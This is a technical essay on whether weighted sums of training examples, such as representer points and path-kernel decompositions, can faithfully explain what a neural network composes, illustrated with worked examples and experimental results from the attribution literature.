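# Can weighted sums of training examples explain what a neural network composes?

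## Explaining an output by its training examples, and what composition adds

Explanation by training examples traces a neural network's output back to the data it learned from. The idea is natural for some outputs. An image classifier labels a photograph "deer" because the photograph resembles pictures that people had labelled as deer, and anyone who looks at those pictures can see much of the reason for the label. Language models, which produce text, can also give answers that no training example contains. In *Generalization or Hallucination?*, Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) describe a model that learns the sentence "Alice lives in Paris" and can then answer that Alice speaks French.

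A neural network is a mathematical function with millions or billions of parameters, which are numbers that are adjusted during training. A loss function measures how far the network's outputs on the training examples are from the desired ones, and gradient descent lowers this loss in many small steps. *Can neural networks extrapolate?* (Courtois, Morel and Arias, 2022) gives each step as w ← w − η∇L, where w is the parameters, ∇L is the gradient (how fast the loss would change if each parameter changed slightly) and η is the step size. Training examples affect the finished network only through these steps. The network contains no record of which example led to which behaviour, so a method that explains an output by training examples has to work out the connection afterwards.

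Many such methods rest on a measure of similarity. On the way from input to output, a network converts each input into lists of numbers called features. In an image network some features may respond to edges and others to fur or antlers; training shapes them, and nobody specifies them by hand. A kernel is a function that scores how similar two inputs are, and it equals the dot product of their feature vectors: multiply the two lists entry by entry and add the products. A kernel machine is a model that predicts by comparing a new input x with every training example x₁ to xₙ:

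f(x) = α₁k(x, x₁) + α₂k(x, x₂) + … + αₙk(x, xₙ)

Training sets each weight α, and some versions add a constant. A positive term raises the output and a negative term lowers it. Courtois and colleagues point out that people find this form easy to interpret because, if the kernel is largest when two inputs are identical and shrinks with distance, the closest examples are responsible for the output.

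A representer-style decomposition is any way of writing a model's output as a sum over training examples, where each term is a weight times the example's similarity to the input. The name comes from the representer theorems of kernel theory, which Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2018) adapted to the last layer of a deep network in *Representer Point Selection for Explaining Deep Neural Networks*. In *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP*, Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2021) classify that method under "influential examples", separate from other families of explanation such as those that mark the words in an input that mattered most.

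The model can handle the deer by interpolation, which means answering from training examples that it treats as similar to the input. The sentence about Alice requires composition, which means combining facts or skills that the model learned from different examples. To infer that Alice speaks French, the model needs one example that places her in Paris and others that connect living in Paris with speaking French.

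### What counts as near

The definition of interpolation depends on which inputs count as "similar". Inputs can be similar in their raw form or in the model's own features, and these two measures often give different results. Shifting a photograph of a deer a few pixels to the left changes most of its pixel values, though any useful classifier will treat the two versions almost alike. Yeh and colleagues compared several ways of finding the training images most similar to a test image from CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. Plain Euclidean distance did not track the class of the images, but scores computed from the network's features did. For a picture of a dog, these scores marked other dogs as helpful and horses as harmful.

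Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021), in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, define interpolation by geometry alone. A new point counts as interpolation if it lies in the convex hull of the training data, the region that a tight wrapping around all the points would enclose. Anything outside is extrapolation. They cite a theorem about points drawn uniformly from a ball in d dimensions. As d grows, a new point almost surely falls outside the hull unless the number of training points exceeds 2^(d/2)/d, which is about 11 trillion for d = 100. MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, has several hundred pixels per image, and the experiments used 50,000 training images. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)* (2020) gives the intuition that nearly all of a high-dimensional shape's volume is close to its boundary, so a new point is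 likely to lie beyond the points already collected.

By this definition, almost everything a successful image classifier does is extrapolation. The deer photograph falls outside the hull, and the question about Alice presumably would too, under any numerical encoding of the text with enough dimensions. A test that classifies both as extrapolation cannot distinguish resemblance from composition.

Most test images still fall outside the convex hull of the training images when both are represented by a network's features instead of pixels. Balestriero and colleagues randomly chose 30 of the 512 features that a trained image network computes. In that reduced space, the hull contained 14% of MNIST's test images, 1% of those from the much larger ImageNet collection, and none of CIFAR's. Bonnasse-Gahot (2022), in *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*,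 argued in response that the features lie in a much simpler space. He trained an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input to a few numbers and reconstructs it from them, on a layer of 128 features. Eight numbers, and in some cases four, were enough to preserve the classifier's accuracy, and most test images lay inside the hull in that compressed space.

However, compression can produce this result artificially. Balestriero and colleagues had applied eight common dimension-reduction techniques to the corners of a high-dimensional cube. No corner of such a cube lies in the hull of the others, yet the resulting two-dimensional pictures were heavily skewed towards interpolation. Bonnasse-Gahot's accuracy check shows that his compression kept the information the classifier needs, but it doesn't show that the compression kept the geometry.

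His other finding is sturdier and more useful here. The closer a test image lay to its nearest training example, the more likely the network was to classify it correctly, and this held in the original 128 features as well as in the compressed space. When he used both distance and hull membership to predict correctness, distance did most of the work. The networks were small image classifiers, so the result does not carry over to language models by default, but it supports treating interpolation as a matter of distance in learned features. (Machine-learning papers also speak of an "interpolation regime" when a model fits its training data with zero loss. That is a different idea.)

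In the case of Alice, measuring nearness in features can make composition look like interpolation from a near neighbour. Suppose the training data also include Bob, who lives in Paris and speaks French. As a string of words, "Alice speaks" is no closer to "Bob speaks" than to the same phrase with any other name. But it may be much closer in the model's features, if learning where people live has given Alice and Bob overlapping features. A representer-style decomposition could then assign a large term to "Bob speaks French". The combining would still have happened, but inside the similarity score, which the sum takes as given.

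A shared fact does not guarantee shared features either. *Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It* (2026) separates "active" facts, which support further inferences, from "inert" facts, which a model can recall but which do not support such inferences in a given task. Generalization correlated with whether a fact was linearly readable, meaning that a simple weighted sum of the model's features is enough to recover it. How well the model recalled the fact did not explain the difference. Two models could store the same sentence about Alice but differ in whether it makes her features more similar to Bob's.

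### Reasoning outside the context

In out-of-context reasoning, a model draws a conclusion from facts that appeared in its training data but not in the prompt. It can do this deductively, by combining stated facts, or inductively, by inferring an unstated fact from many examples.

*Out-of-Context Reasoning in LLMs* (Evans, 2026) illustrates the deductive form with the question of who won the Nobel Prize for literature in the year Taylor Swift was born. A model that replies "Camilo José Cela" without writing out any steps has presumably combined her birth year, 1989, with the list of laureates. For the inductive form, Treutlein and colleagues (2024), in *Connecting the Dots*, trained a language model on distances between a place called only "City 50337" and known cities, all at least 2,000 kilometres away. The model could then identify the place as Paris and answer questions about its food.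 A single distance is compatible with a ring of locations, so no one training example identifies the city. Each example is indirect evidence, meaning that it supports the behaviour without containing an instance of it.

### Three standards of faithfulness

People can find an explanation convincing even when it is wrong about the model. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) calls this convincing quality plausibility, and uses faithfulness for how accurately an explanation reflects the model's actual reasoning process. The distinction matters for training examples because a list of sentences about Paris will look like a good explanation of the output "French" whether or not the model used them. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) reviews methods that divide an output among the features of its input. It describes several measures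 of faithfulness and notes that a method can do well on one and fail another. The same is true when the output is divided among training examples, so three standards need separate names.

The reconstruction standard requires the contributions to add up to the model's actual output. Sarpong and Commey observe that any method built to satisfy the corresponding check on input features passes it trivially. The requirement is also a weak constraint, because a thousand contributions have to satisfy only one equation. Similarly, two diners can split a bill of 10 as 5 and 5 or as 9 and 1, and we can't tell from the total which split matches what they ate.

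Under the removal standard, the contributions have to predict what happens when someone deletes the examples and retrains the model. The simplest version, which *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) describes as leave-one-out attribution, deletes a single example, retrains, and compares the outputs. The same test can be applied to a group of examples. *DATE-LM* (2025), a benchmark for language models, applies it to planted errors. It corrupted facts in the training data, for instance replacing Italy with Canada, and used each attribution method to rank the examples behind the resulting false answers. It then deleted the ten highest-ranked examples for each entity, retrained the model, and measured how often the model still gave the false answer. Attribution methods lowered that rate more than the simpler baselines did.

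The mechanism standard, which is closest to Jacovi and Goldberg's definition, requires the contributions to correspond to how the model learned and computes the answer. A pupil who copies a result from the back of the textbook and then writes out correct working would fail this standard, because the working is not how the pupil got the answer. Some models meet the standard by design. *Wrapper Boxes* (2023) focuses on models that tie each prediction directly to specific training examples, so the examples shown to the user are the ones that determined the prediction. An ordinary language model does not consult its training examples when it answers, and it can be unclear even when the model combines what it learned from them. *Tell, Don't Show* (Meinke and Evans, 2023) leaves open whether a model retrieves separate facts and reasons from them when it answers, or has already derived and stored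 the conclusion during training.

A decomposition can satisfy reconstruction and fail removal because crossing out a term leaves the others unchanged, while retraining without that example can change the other weights and the features, and with them every similarity score. In a simple case of composition, the two standards are incompatible. Suppose a model's score for "French" is 1 if its training data contain both "Alice lives in Paris" and "people in Paris speak French", and 0 if either is missing. Reconstruction requires the contributions of the two facts to add up to 1, but removal requires each to equal 1, because deleting either fact lowers the score from 1 to 0. If the two examples were instead photographs of deer that each independently added one half to the score, contributions of one half would meet both standards.

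The case of Alice violates the assumption that scores are additive, meaning that the effect of a group of examples is the sum of their separate effects. Jacovi and Goldberg identify a similar assumption behind explanations that highlight parts of an input, and decline to endorse it.

Passing the removal test does not reveal the mechanism either. Retraining without "Alice lives in Paris" could show that the answer depends on that sentence, but not whether the model joins two stored facts or has simply learned to represent Alice much as it represents Bob.

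Faithfulness also comes in degrees. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that probably no method can be strictly faithful, and that researchers should measure how far a method falls short and on which inputs. For example, TRAK, a widely used attribution method, approximates the network by a kernel machine and then estimates the effect of leaving each example out. Tong, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding What TRAK Gets Right and Wrong*, prove that these approximations can introduce significant errors and still distinguish highly influential examples from weakly influential ones. That may be enough for choosing which documents to inspect, but not for predicting the output after documents are deleted.

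To explain an answer that a network composes, like the one about Alice, a weighted sum of training examples would have to match the output, predict the result of retraining without those examples, and correspond to how the network put the answer together.

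## Representer points: writing the last layer as a sum over training examples

A kernel machine is a weighted sum over its training examples by design. Kernel theory also has a stronger result, the representer theorem, which gives conditions under which training arrives at such a sum even though other functions were available. Suppose that training can select any function h from the space that a kernel k generates. This space includes weighted sums of similarities to any points at all, not just to training examples. Training selects the h that minimises

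(1/n) [L(h(x₁), y₁) + … + L(h(xₙ), yₙ)] + g(‖h‖)

where L is the loss on one example, y is the desired output, ‖h‖ is the size of the function as the kernel measures it, and g is any increasing function. The solution always has the form

h(x) = α₁k(x, x₁) + α₂k(x, x₂) + … + αₙk(x, xₙ)

This is because we can split h into a part built from similarities to the training examples and a remainder at right angles to them. The remainder is zero at every training example, so it cannot lower the loss, but it increases the penalty g. The best function therefore has no remainder. George Kimeldorf and Grace Wahba proved a version of this in 1971, and Bernhard Schölkopf, Ralf Herbrich and Alex Smola extended it to general losses and penalties in 2001.

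The theorem requires a kernel that stays fixed during training, but a deep network's features, and therefore its kernel, change at every gradient step. Yeh and colleagues add that the theorem describes a global minimum, which is difficult if not impossible to find for a deep network. Their version avoids both problems because it covers only the last layer, treats the features that reach this layer as given, and requires only a stationary point, a setting of the weights at which the gradient is zero.

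### From a zero gradient to a sum

The last layer of a typical classifier is linear. It has a list of weights w for each class, and the class's score for an input t is the dot product s_t = w·f_t, where f_t is the list of the input's final features. The softmax function then turns the scores for all classes into probabilities. Training minimises the average loss plus a penalty λ‖w‖², which discourages large weights.

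At a stationary point the gradient with respect to w is zero. Write L′ᵢ for how fast the loss on example i changes as its score rises. By the chain rule, each example contributes L′ᵢ times its features, so

(1/n)(L′₁f₁ + … + L′ₙfₙ) + 2λw = 0

Solving for w gives

w = α₁f₁ + … + αₙfₙ, with αᵢ = −L′ᵢ/(2λn)

and taking the dot product of both sides with f_t gives

s_t = α₁(f₁·f_t) + … + αₙ(fₙ·f_t)

This is a representer-style decomposition whose kernel is the dot product of final features. It requires the penalty, because without it w drops out of the equation and can't be solved for. Yeh and colleagues call each term a representer value. An example is "excitatory" for the class if its value is positive and "inhibitory" if it is negative.

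A small case shows what the weights mean. Suppose a network has two final features, one for antlers and one for grass, and a last layer that should output +1 for a deer and −1 for anything else. Take half the squared error as the loss, so that L′ is the score minus the target, and set λ = 1/6. With three training photographs, 2λn = 1, and each α is simply the target minus the score. The minimum is at w = (0.75, −0.25). A new photograph with features (2, 1) then has these terms:

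| Training photograph | Features | Target | Score | α | Term for the new photograph |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deer on a road | (1, 0) | +1 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.25 × 2 = 0.5 |
| Sheep in a field | (0, 1) | −1 | −0.25 | −0.75 | −0.75 × 1 = −0.75 |
| Deer in a field | (1, 1) | +1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 × 3 = 1.5 |

The terms add up to 1.25, the same value the layer computes directly as 0.75 × 2 − 0.25 × 1. The sheep has the largest weight because the layer fits it worst.

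However, other weights reconstruct the output equally well. The features of the deer in a field are the sum of the other two feature lists, so the weights 0.75, −0.25 and 0 produce the same w and the same score for every photograph. The deer in a field now contributes nothing, whereas before it contributed more than the whole output. Tsai, Yeh and Ravikumar (2023), in *Sample based Explanations via Generalized Representers*, prove that whenever the matrix of similarities between training examples has a null space, adding any vector from it to the weights leaves the function unchanged. Such a null space exists whenever there are more training examples than final features, as is usual. They prefer the weights that come from the loss derivative because these measure how sensitive the loss is to each prediction. This is a sensible convention, but matching the output does not require it.

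Neither set of weights predicts the effect of removing a training example. If we delete the deer in a field and refit the layer with the same λ, w becomes (0.6, −0.6) and the new photograph's score falls by 0.65 to 0.6. The two decompositions suggested drops of 1.5 and 0. This mismatch occurs even though the features stay fixed and the task doesn't require composition.

### Explaining a network that somebody has already trained

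Many networks were trained without the penalty, and Hammoudeh and Lowd (2022) point out in *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* that the last layer has seldom reached a stationary point when training stops. Yeh and colleagues therefore freeze the lower layers and refit the last one with the penalty added. They use the original network's outputs as targets instead of the true labels, so that the new layer imitates the old one. A smaller λ allows a closer imitation, but the refitting can take longer to converge.

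They checked the imitation on VGG-16, a standard image network, with CIFAR-10 photographs and λ = 0.001. The network's output probabilities had a correlation of almost 1 with those rebuilt from the sum, on both training and test images. This tests the refitting, since the algebra guarantees that the sum matches the refitted layer. The test is fairly easy to pass because most of the probabilities were close to 0 or 1, so two networks that merely agree on the class of nearly every image would also correlate strongly.

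After a single refit of about 7 seconds, the representer point method took 0.1 seconds on average to score all the CIFAR-10 training images against one test image. Influence functions, the main alternative, took 267 seconds.

Another experiment used the weights to find wrong labels. Yeh and colleagues took images of cars and horses, flipped 40 percent of the labels, and trained a simple classifier, which reached a test accuracy of only 0.55. A simulated inspector then checked the training images in order of the size of α and corrected the wrong labels. This found as many wrong labels as influence functions did and led to higher test accuracy, and both methods did better than checking at random. The result is useful for cleaning data but provides little evidence about explanation. The inspector used only the weights, not the similarities, and α is large wherever the classifier fits a label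 badly, so sorting by α is close to sorting by error.

The antelope case does concern particular outputs. A network trained on animal photographs misclassified 15 of 181 test images of antelopes, 12 of them as deer. For all 12, the same four training images were among the strongest inhibitory examples for "antelope". These four images showed antelopes alongside other animals, such as zebras or elephants, and were labeled as the other animal. Yeh and colleagues concluded that the network had learned from such labels to suppress "antelope" when small antelopes appear with large objects. They suggested cleaning the data or allowing several labels per image.

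The diagnosis is plausible, and a person looking through the data would probably not have found those four images quickly. But later work makes the agreement between the 12 lists weaker evidence for it. *Representer Point Selection via Local Jacobian Expansion for Post-hoc Classifier Explanation* (Sui, Wu and Sanner, 2021) ran the method on four different CIFAR-10 test images that a network had assigned to the same class. All four had the same top three training images, in the same order. If the method tends to return one list per class, then 12 antelopes could share four inhibitory images whether or not those images caused the 12 mistakes. Retraining the network without the four images would show whether they did.

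The repetition occurs because a good classifier gives inputs of one class similar final features. If f_t is nearly the same for every deer, apart from its magnitude, then the terms αᵢ(fᵢ·f_t) come in nearly the same order for every deer. The more similar the lower layers make inputs of the same class, the less a sum over final features can reveal about an individual input.

### Repairs and extensions

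Sui and colleagues also found that the lists depend on λ. For a single test image, they varied λ between 0.00001 and 0.1 and got different top examples. This makes it unclear whether the explanation applies to the original network or the refitted one.

Their alternative needs no penalty. It moves the last layer's weights one small step to a nearby point where the loss is higher, then uses the gradients and curvature there to write the original weights as a sum over training examples. The resulting lists differed between test images of the same class and stayed the same when the step size varied twentyfold. On the label-cleaning task with images, searching 40 percent of the data with the new method found about 60 more wrong labels than with the old one, an improvement of 3 percent. However, the new method divides the output among training examples somewhat arbitrarily. Each example receives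 an equal share of the nearby weights plus its own correction. The equal shares are needed to make the total correct, but only the corrections distinguish one example from another.

Other variants change the last layer, the type of model or the penalty. *DualView* (Yolcu, Wiegand and colleagues, 2024) refits the last layer as a support vector machine, a classifier that depends only on the examples near or beyond the boundary between classes. All other examples get a weight of exactly zero, so the lists of contributing examples are short. *TREX* (2020) applies the idea to ensembles of decision trees, with a kernel that captures the structure the trees have learned. *Representer Point Selection for Explaining Regularized High-dimensional Models* (2023) derives similar sums for other penalties, including those that force most parameters to zero, and uses the sums to explain recommendations.

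Tsai and colleagues give a more general justification for all these sums. They list properties that an explanation by training examples should have. For example, a training example that has no effect on its own prediction should have no effect on any other, and a small change in the input should not change the contributions abruptly. They prove that a contribution satisfies their conditions only if it is a weight times a similarity, where the weight depends only on the training example. Reconstruction is a further condition, which they call efficiency. None of these properties concerns retraining or how the network computes its output, so the theorem narrows the choice of explanations but does not show that any of them is faithful to either.

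### How much the last layer misses

Chih-Kuan Yeh, first author of the original representer point paper, later reported that the method worked poorly on text. In *First is Better Than Last for Language Data Influence* (2022), Yeh, Taly and colleagues trained BERT, a language model, to recognise toxic comments. For each test comment, they deleted between 10 and 100 of the 50,000 training examples, starting with those that a method ranked as most supportive, and retrained the model ten times for each number deleted. Deleting the top representer points lowered the model's score for the correct answer by 0.008 on average. The drop was 0.100 when they ranked examples by comparing gradients in the first layer, which represents individual words.

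They attribute this to cancellation. Nearly every example uses the weights in the last layer, so many examples have large but opposing effects there. In a small text classifier, the average cosine similarity between the gradients of different examples (1 means the same direction, 0 means unrelated) was 0.035 in the first layer and 0.23 in the last. They caution that the finding may not extend to models that generate text.

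Tsai and colleagues ran a similar test that makes it possible to separate the two factors in each term. They trained small networks on two image tasks and two text tasks, deleted up to 10 percent of the training data, starting with the examples that counted most against a prediction, and measured how far the prediction rose after retraining. Higher numbers are better:

| Task | Random deletion | Representer points | Final features, tracked weights | Gradients of all layers, tracked weights |
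|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits (MNIST) | −0.50 | 2.51 | 3.44 | 3.52 |
| Photographs (CIFAR-10) | 0.14 | 1.65 | 2.26 | 3.26 |
| Toxic comments | 0.15 | 0.37 | 1.34 | 2.08 |
| News topics | 0.19 | 0.86 | 2.14 | 2.56 |

"Tracked" weights add up an example's loss derivatives throughout training, instead of using the derivative at the end, when the loss has flattened and the derivatives carry less information. On toxic comments, changing the weights alone raised the result from 0.37 to 1.34, and also replacing the final features with gradients from every layer raised it to 2.08. Both the weights and the features therefore contributed to the problem, and on the text tasks the weights contributed more. On the digits, the choice of similarity made no clear difference.

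Vitel and Chhabra (2025), in *First is Not Really Better Than Last*, reopened the question with larger language models. They tested gradient-based influence scores, not representer points, by adding wrong labels to the training data, removing the 30 percent of examples that each score rated lowest, and retraining. When they averaged the scores as usual, the last layer was generally the worst choice, and the best layers, often in the middle of the network, gave accuracies 10 to 15 percent higher on Mistral 7B. But when they had each validation example vote on which training examples to remove, one last-layer score rose from twelfth place to joint first. Cancellation barely correlated with performance. The last layer evidently contains more information about the training data than the early deletion tests suggested, at least about which labels are wrong.

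Some information does not reach the last layer. Hammoudeh and Lowd describe attacks that plant harmful training examples. On the same architecture and dataset, some of these attacks are visible in the last layer, while others are visible only in the first. Newer methods for language models therefore do not always use the last layer. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2025) ranks training examples by features and gradients from a layer it selects, and uses the last layer only when no other stands out.

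### Two facts joined below the last layer

None of these experiments involves composition. The derivation, however, is enough to work out what happens to the question about Alice.

Suppose a language model's lower layers go from "Alice" to "Paris" and from "Paris" to "French", then pass the result to the last layer. The last layer scores every possible next word, so each position in the training text counts as one example, with the following word as its label. The derivation doesn't involve the lower layers, so it still applies unchanged. If the last layer is at a stationary point, the terms add up exactly to the score for "French". The large positive terms come from positions with similar final features where the next word was "French", such as in "Bob speaks French" or "she translated the novel into French".

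Now suppose another network guesses what language people speak from the spelling of their first names. If it happens to produce the same final features as the first network for the training text and for the question about Alice, it will have the same refitted last layer and the same decomposition, term by term. So we can't tell from the sum which network combined two facts and which used a crude shortcut.

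The sentence "Alice lives in Paris" fares worse than that. With cross-entropy, the usual loss for predicting words, L′ for the word "French" is the probability that the model assigns to "French" at a given position, minus 1 if "French" really is the next word. It never is in "Alice lives in Paris". So L′ is positive at every position in the sentence, and α is negative. Unless the final features there point away from those of the question, the sentence can only count as evidence against "French". Yet for a model that does combine the two facts, deleting this sentence would destroy the answer. (Refitting to the model's own outputs, as Yeh and colleagues do, makes the sign less certain, but it gives the sentence no particular reason to appear as support.)

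The decomposition therefore meets the reconstruction standard exactly for the refitted layer and approximately for the original network. It can fail the removal standard badly on a composed answer, giving the wrong sign to a fact that the answer depends on. Its account of the mechanism correctly describes the final multiplication of features by weights but leaves out the step where the model combined the facts.

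One could respond by applying the theorem to a hidden layer, which Yeh and colleagues note is possible if one treats that layer's output as the thing to explain. A sum for the part of the network that represents "Paris" might well include "Alice lives in Paris". But someone would first have to find that part, and the new sum would again leave everything beneath that part unexplained. Pruthi, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*, considered it unclear how to use representer points to study influence that passes through lower layers, partly because a stationary point is harder to compute there.

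A better defence is that the similarities are worth knowing in themselves. Training produced the features, so if "Alice speaks" has come to resemble "Bob speaks" more than "Greta speaks", that resemblance is part of what the model has learned. Schoenegger and Roth (2026) offer some support in *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods*. They fine-tuned 35 language models and compared 12 ways of scoring training documents, including the similarity of final-layer features. In the individual cases they inspected, features and gradients often grouped documents by the behaviour the documents called for, even when they shared little vocabulary. For instance, refusals of unsafe requests appeared next to answers about the model's knowledge cutoff date.

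The same study shows why such a grouping cannot stand in for the other standards. Rankings by final-layer features and by gradients had little in common. Schoenegger and Roth could predict how one method ordered a pair of documents from the other method's order with at most 65 percent accuracy, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Neither ranking gives the true effect of removing documents, and they differ too much for both to be close to it.

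The defence also does not explain how Alice's features came to resemble Bob's. To find out which training sentences produced the resemblance, one would have to retrain the model without "Alice lives in Paris" and measure the similarity again, or use a kernel that covers every layer and every training step, as path kernels do.

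## Following the whole training run: path kernels

Representer points compare inputs by their final features alone. Comparing gradients instead brings in every layer. The gradient ∇f(x) lists how fast the output for x would change if each parameter changed slightly. The tangent kernel is the dot product of two such lists at one moment t of training:

K_t(x, x′) = ∇f_t(x) · ∇f_t(x′)

If a small training step raises the output for x′, the output for x also rises when this number is positive, falls when it is negative, and barely moves when it is zero. Two inputs are similar in this sense if training on one changes the output for the other. The gradient with respect to the last layer's weights is the list of final features, so the kernel of the representer point method is one part of the tangent kernel, and the gradients for the other layers make up the rest.

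### Networks wide enough to keep their kernel

Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018) introduced the tangent kernel in *Neural Tangent Kernel*. In an ordinary network, the kernel starts out random because the initial parameters are random, and it changes as training moves them. They proved that as the hidden layers become infinitely wide, the kernel comes to depend only on the depth of the network, the type of unit and the spread of the initial parameters, and it stays constant during training.

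As a network approaches this limit, the activity of each hidden unit changes less during training, although the many small changes together still alter the output. The Alignment Forum discussion *NTK GP models of neural nets can't learn features* takes this to mean that, to first order, no individual neuron learns to compute anything new. The architecture fixes all the similarities between examples before training begins, which limits what such a network can compose.

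A fixed kernel can still do well on easy tasks. In *Gradient Kernel Regression*, Calder (2021) computed the tangent kernel of a small image network with random weights and used it to tell handwritten 1s from 7s, with a weighted sum of similarities to 100 reference images. The sum was about 99 percent accurate before the network had trained, and the trained network never did better. Calder got a similar result for birds and cats, but in that test the random layers sat on top of a large network already trained to recognise images. Guo, He and Morel (2026) note in *On Interpolation Formulas Describing Neural Network Generalization* that trained networks beat the kernels of random ones by substantial margins on harder tasks.

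### From gradient flow to a sum over examples

Pedro Domingos, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, proved in *Every Model Learned by Gradient Descent Is Approximately a Kernel Machine* (2020) that a sum over training examples exists even if the kernel changes throughout training. The proof needs little more than the chain rule. It replaces the separate steps of gradient descent with gradient flow, in which the parameters w move continuously downhill:

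dw/dt = −∇L

The output for an input x changes only because the parameters move, so

df_t(x)/dt = ∇f_t(x) · dw/dt

The loss L is an average over n training examples. Each one contributes its loss derivative, now written L′ᵢ(t) because it changes during training, times its gradient ∇f_t(xᵢ). Substituting this for ∇L turns the products of gradients into tangent kernels:

df_t(x)/dt = −(1/n) [L′₁(t)K_t(x, x₁) + … + L′ₙ(t)K_t(x, xₙ)]

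Courtois and colleagues point out that this rate of change is exactly a kernel machine at every instant. Adding it up from the start of training to the end, at time T, gives

f_T(x) = f₀(x) + C₁(x) + … + Cₙ(x), with Cᵢ(x) = −(1/n) ∫₀ᵀ L′ᵢ(t)K_t(x, xᵢ) dt

Here f₀ is the initial model, and Cᵢ(x) is the total effect that example i had on the output for x during training.

One more step makes the result look like a kernel machine. The path kernel P(x, xᵢ) is the tangent kernel added up over the whole of training. If we divide each contribution by the path kernel and call the result aᵢ(x), then

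f_T(x) = a₁(x)P(x, x₁) + … + aₙ(x)P(x, xₙ) + f₀(x)

### An exact total with unusual weights

In an ordinary kernel machine, each training example has a fixed weight that is the same for every input. Here the weight depends on the input. Suppose that, ignoring the factor 1/n, −L′ for one training example is 0.8 during the first hour of training and 0.2 during the second, when the network already fits the example better. Input A has a tangent kernel with the example of 1 in the first hour and 0 in the second, while input B has 0 in the first and 1 in the second. Both have a path kernel of 1, but the example contributed 0.8 to A and 0.2 to B, so it needs a different weight for each. If an input has a tangent kernel of 1 in the first hour and −1 in the second, its path kernel is 0 but the contribution is 0.6, so no weight works because any weight times 0 is 0.

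For this reason, Atanasov, Bordelon and Pehlevan (2021), in *Neural Networks as Kernel Learners*, do not count the construction as a kernel method in the traditional sense. The contributions Cᵢ(x) are still well defined. Under gradient flow, they and f₀ add up exactly to the output, so they meet the reconstruction standard.

The theorem achieves this by assuming very little, which limits what we can learn from it about a particular network. It applies equally to a network that has memorised random labels and to one that has learned to do arithmetic. Computing the path kernel requires first training the network and recording the path. Retraining without an example would follow a different path, so Cᵢ need not match the effect of removing that example.

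In the Alice example, following the whole path corrects one fault of representer points, which could count "Alice lives in Paris" only as evidence against "French". A step that teaches a model to continue "Alice lives in" with "Paris" can also change how the lower layers represent Alice. If the model already connects Paris with French, that step raises the score for "French" immediately, and the sentence gets positive credit. If the model learns the connection later, more of the credit goes to the text that taught it.

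### Matching stored examples or learning a representation

On Domingos's reading of the theorem, a network memorises its training data and uses the kernel to match new inputs against it. He disagrees with the many researchers who credit deep learning's success to discovering new representations of the data. In a talk, *Deep Networks Are Kernel Machines*, he called deep networks "just kernel machines with a particular kernel", and stressed that the architecture incorporates knowledge. Guo and colleagues take a similar view, in which gradient descent selects features from a space that the architecture has already fixed.

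The main reply is that the network learns the kernel itself. The textbook *The Principles of Deep Learning Theory* (2021) defines representation learning as the process by which a model's features come to depend on the training data. By that definition, a tangent kernel that changes in response to the data is a learned representation.

Atanasov and colleagues analyse a case simple enough to work through by hand. A network with a hidden layer W and an output layer a, both linear, has the tangent kernel

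K(x, x′) = (Wx)·(Wx′) + |a|²(x·x′)

The first term compares the inputs' hidden features, which training can change, and the second compares the raw inputs. In the earlier photograph example, each input has one number for antlers and one for grass, and suppose the target depends only on antlers. With small random weights and many hidden units, the kernel starts out roughly proportional to x·x′, so a deer in a field (1, 1) is as similar to a sheep in a field (0, 1) as to a deer on a road (1, 0). Training aligns W with the antler input until the kernel is roughly proportional to x·x′ plus the product of the two antler values. The deer in the field is now twice as similar to the other deer as to the sheep.

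Atanasov and colleagues also found conditions under which a network becomes an ordinary kernel machine, whose weights on the training examples do not depend on the input. The network's initial parameters have to be small and the data "whitened", which means rescaled so that they vary equally in every direction. The kernel then aligns with the task before the loss falls noticeably, and afterwards it only grows in scale. When they trained a small network on 1,000 whitened images of handwritten 0s and 1s, regression with the final kernel closely matched the network's outputs, while regression with the initial kernel did not. On data that had not been whitened, the kernel was still aligning while the loss fell, and the match was weaker.

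The two sides agree about the formula, but Domingos's conclusion also relies on the assumption that the network merely applies the kernel. That assumption is hard to defend when the labels have reshaped the kernel.

### Filling in shapes

Courtois and colleagues tested Domingos's interpretation on tasks that a simple rule can solve perfectly. They first adapted the theorem to ordinary gradient descent with steps of size η₀, η₁ and so on. The integral becomes a sum over steps, plus an error at most proportional to η₀² + η₁² + …. Taking twice as many steps of half the size halves this bound.

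The kernel was interpretable on simple tasks. In one, a network with layers only ten units wide was trained to separate points on a circle from points in a smaller disc inside it. The training points with the highest kernel similarity to a new point were largely the ones closest to it in the plane.

In another task, each input was a row of 64 cells with two of them marked, and the network had to output whether the middle cell lay between the marks. Distance between the raw rows does not help, because two rows equally far from a third can need different answers. The network trained on 1,024 rows and classified all 2,016 possible rows correctly. Its gradient features formed three groups, for rows with both marks on the left, both on the right, or one on each side. But the rows most similar to any given row were those that shared exactly one mark with it, and Courtois and colleagues found it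 very hard to work out from the kernel alone how the network separated the classes.

The shape task is related but harder. The network is given the outline of a connected shape and has to fill it in. One solution is to move along each row of pixels and count crossings of the outline, since an odd count means the pixel is inside. Courtois and colleagues trained a U-Net, a standard network for turning one image into another, on 10,000 shapes. On new shapes of the same kind, its output overlapped with the correct one by 99.8 percent. On a more convoluted shape, the overlap fell to 51 percent, so the network had not learned the counting rule. Courtois and colleagues take this as support for Domingos, because a machine that compares inputs with known examples should fail on inputs very different from those examples.

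However, the theorem does not explain the failure. Courtois and colleagues could not compute the kernel for the U-Net, and they trained it with an optimiser that their version of the theorem does not cover. They trained the two-mark network by plain gradient descent. It also has a path-kernel sum, yet it is right on every possible input.

Small changes to the architecture also made a large difference. For a one-dimensional version of the counting problem, Courtois and colleagues built a network whose structure suited the rule, trained it on rows with 10 marks and tested it on rows with 20. When the network was wide enough, it learned the rule, with an error of about one in ten million. Narrower versions could have represented the rule but never learned it, and enlarging one filter also stopped the network from converging. Whether a network extrapolates depends on which similarities its training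 produces, and the theorem does not determine those similarities.

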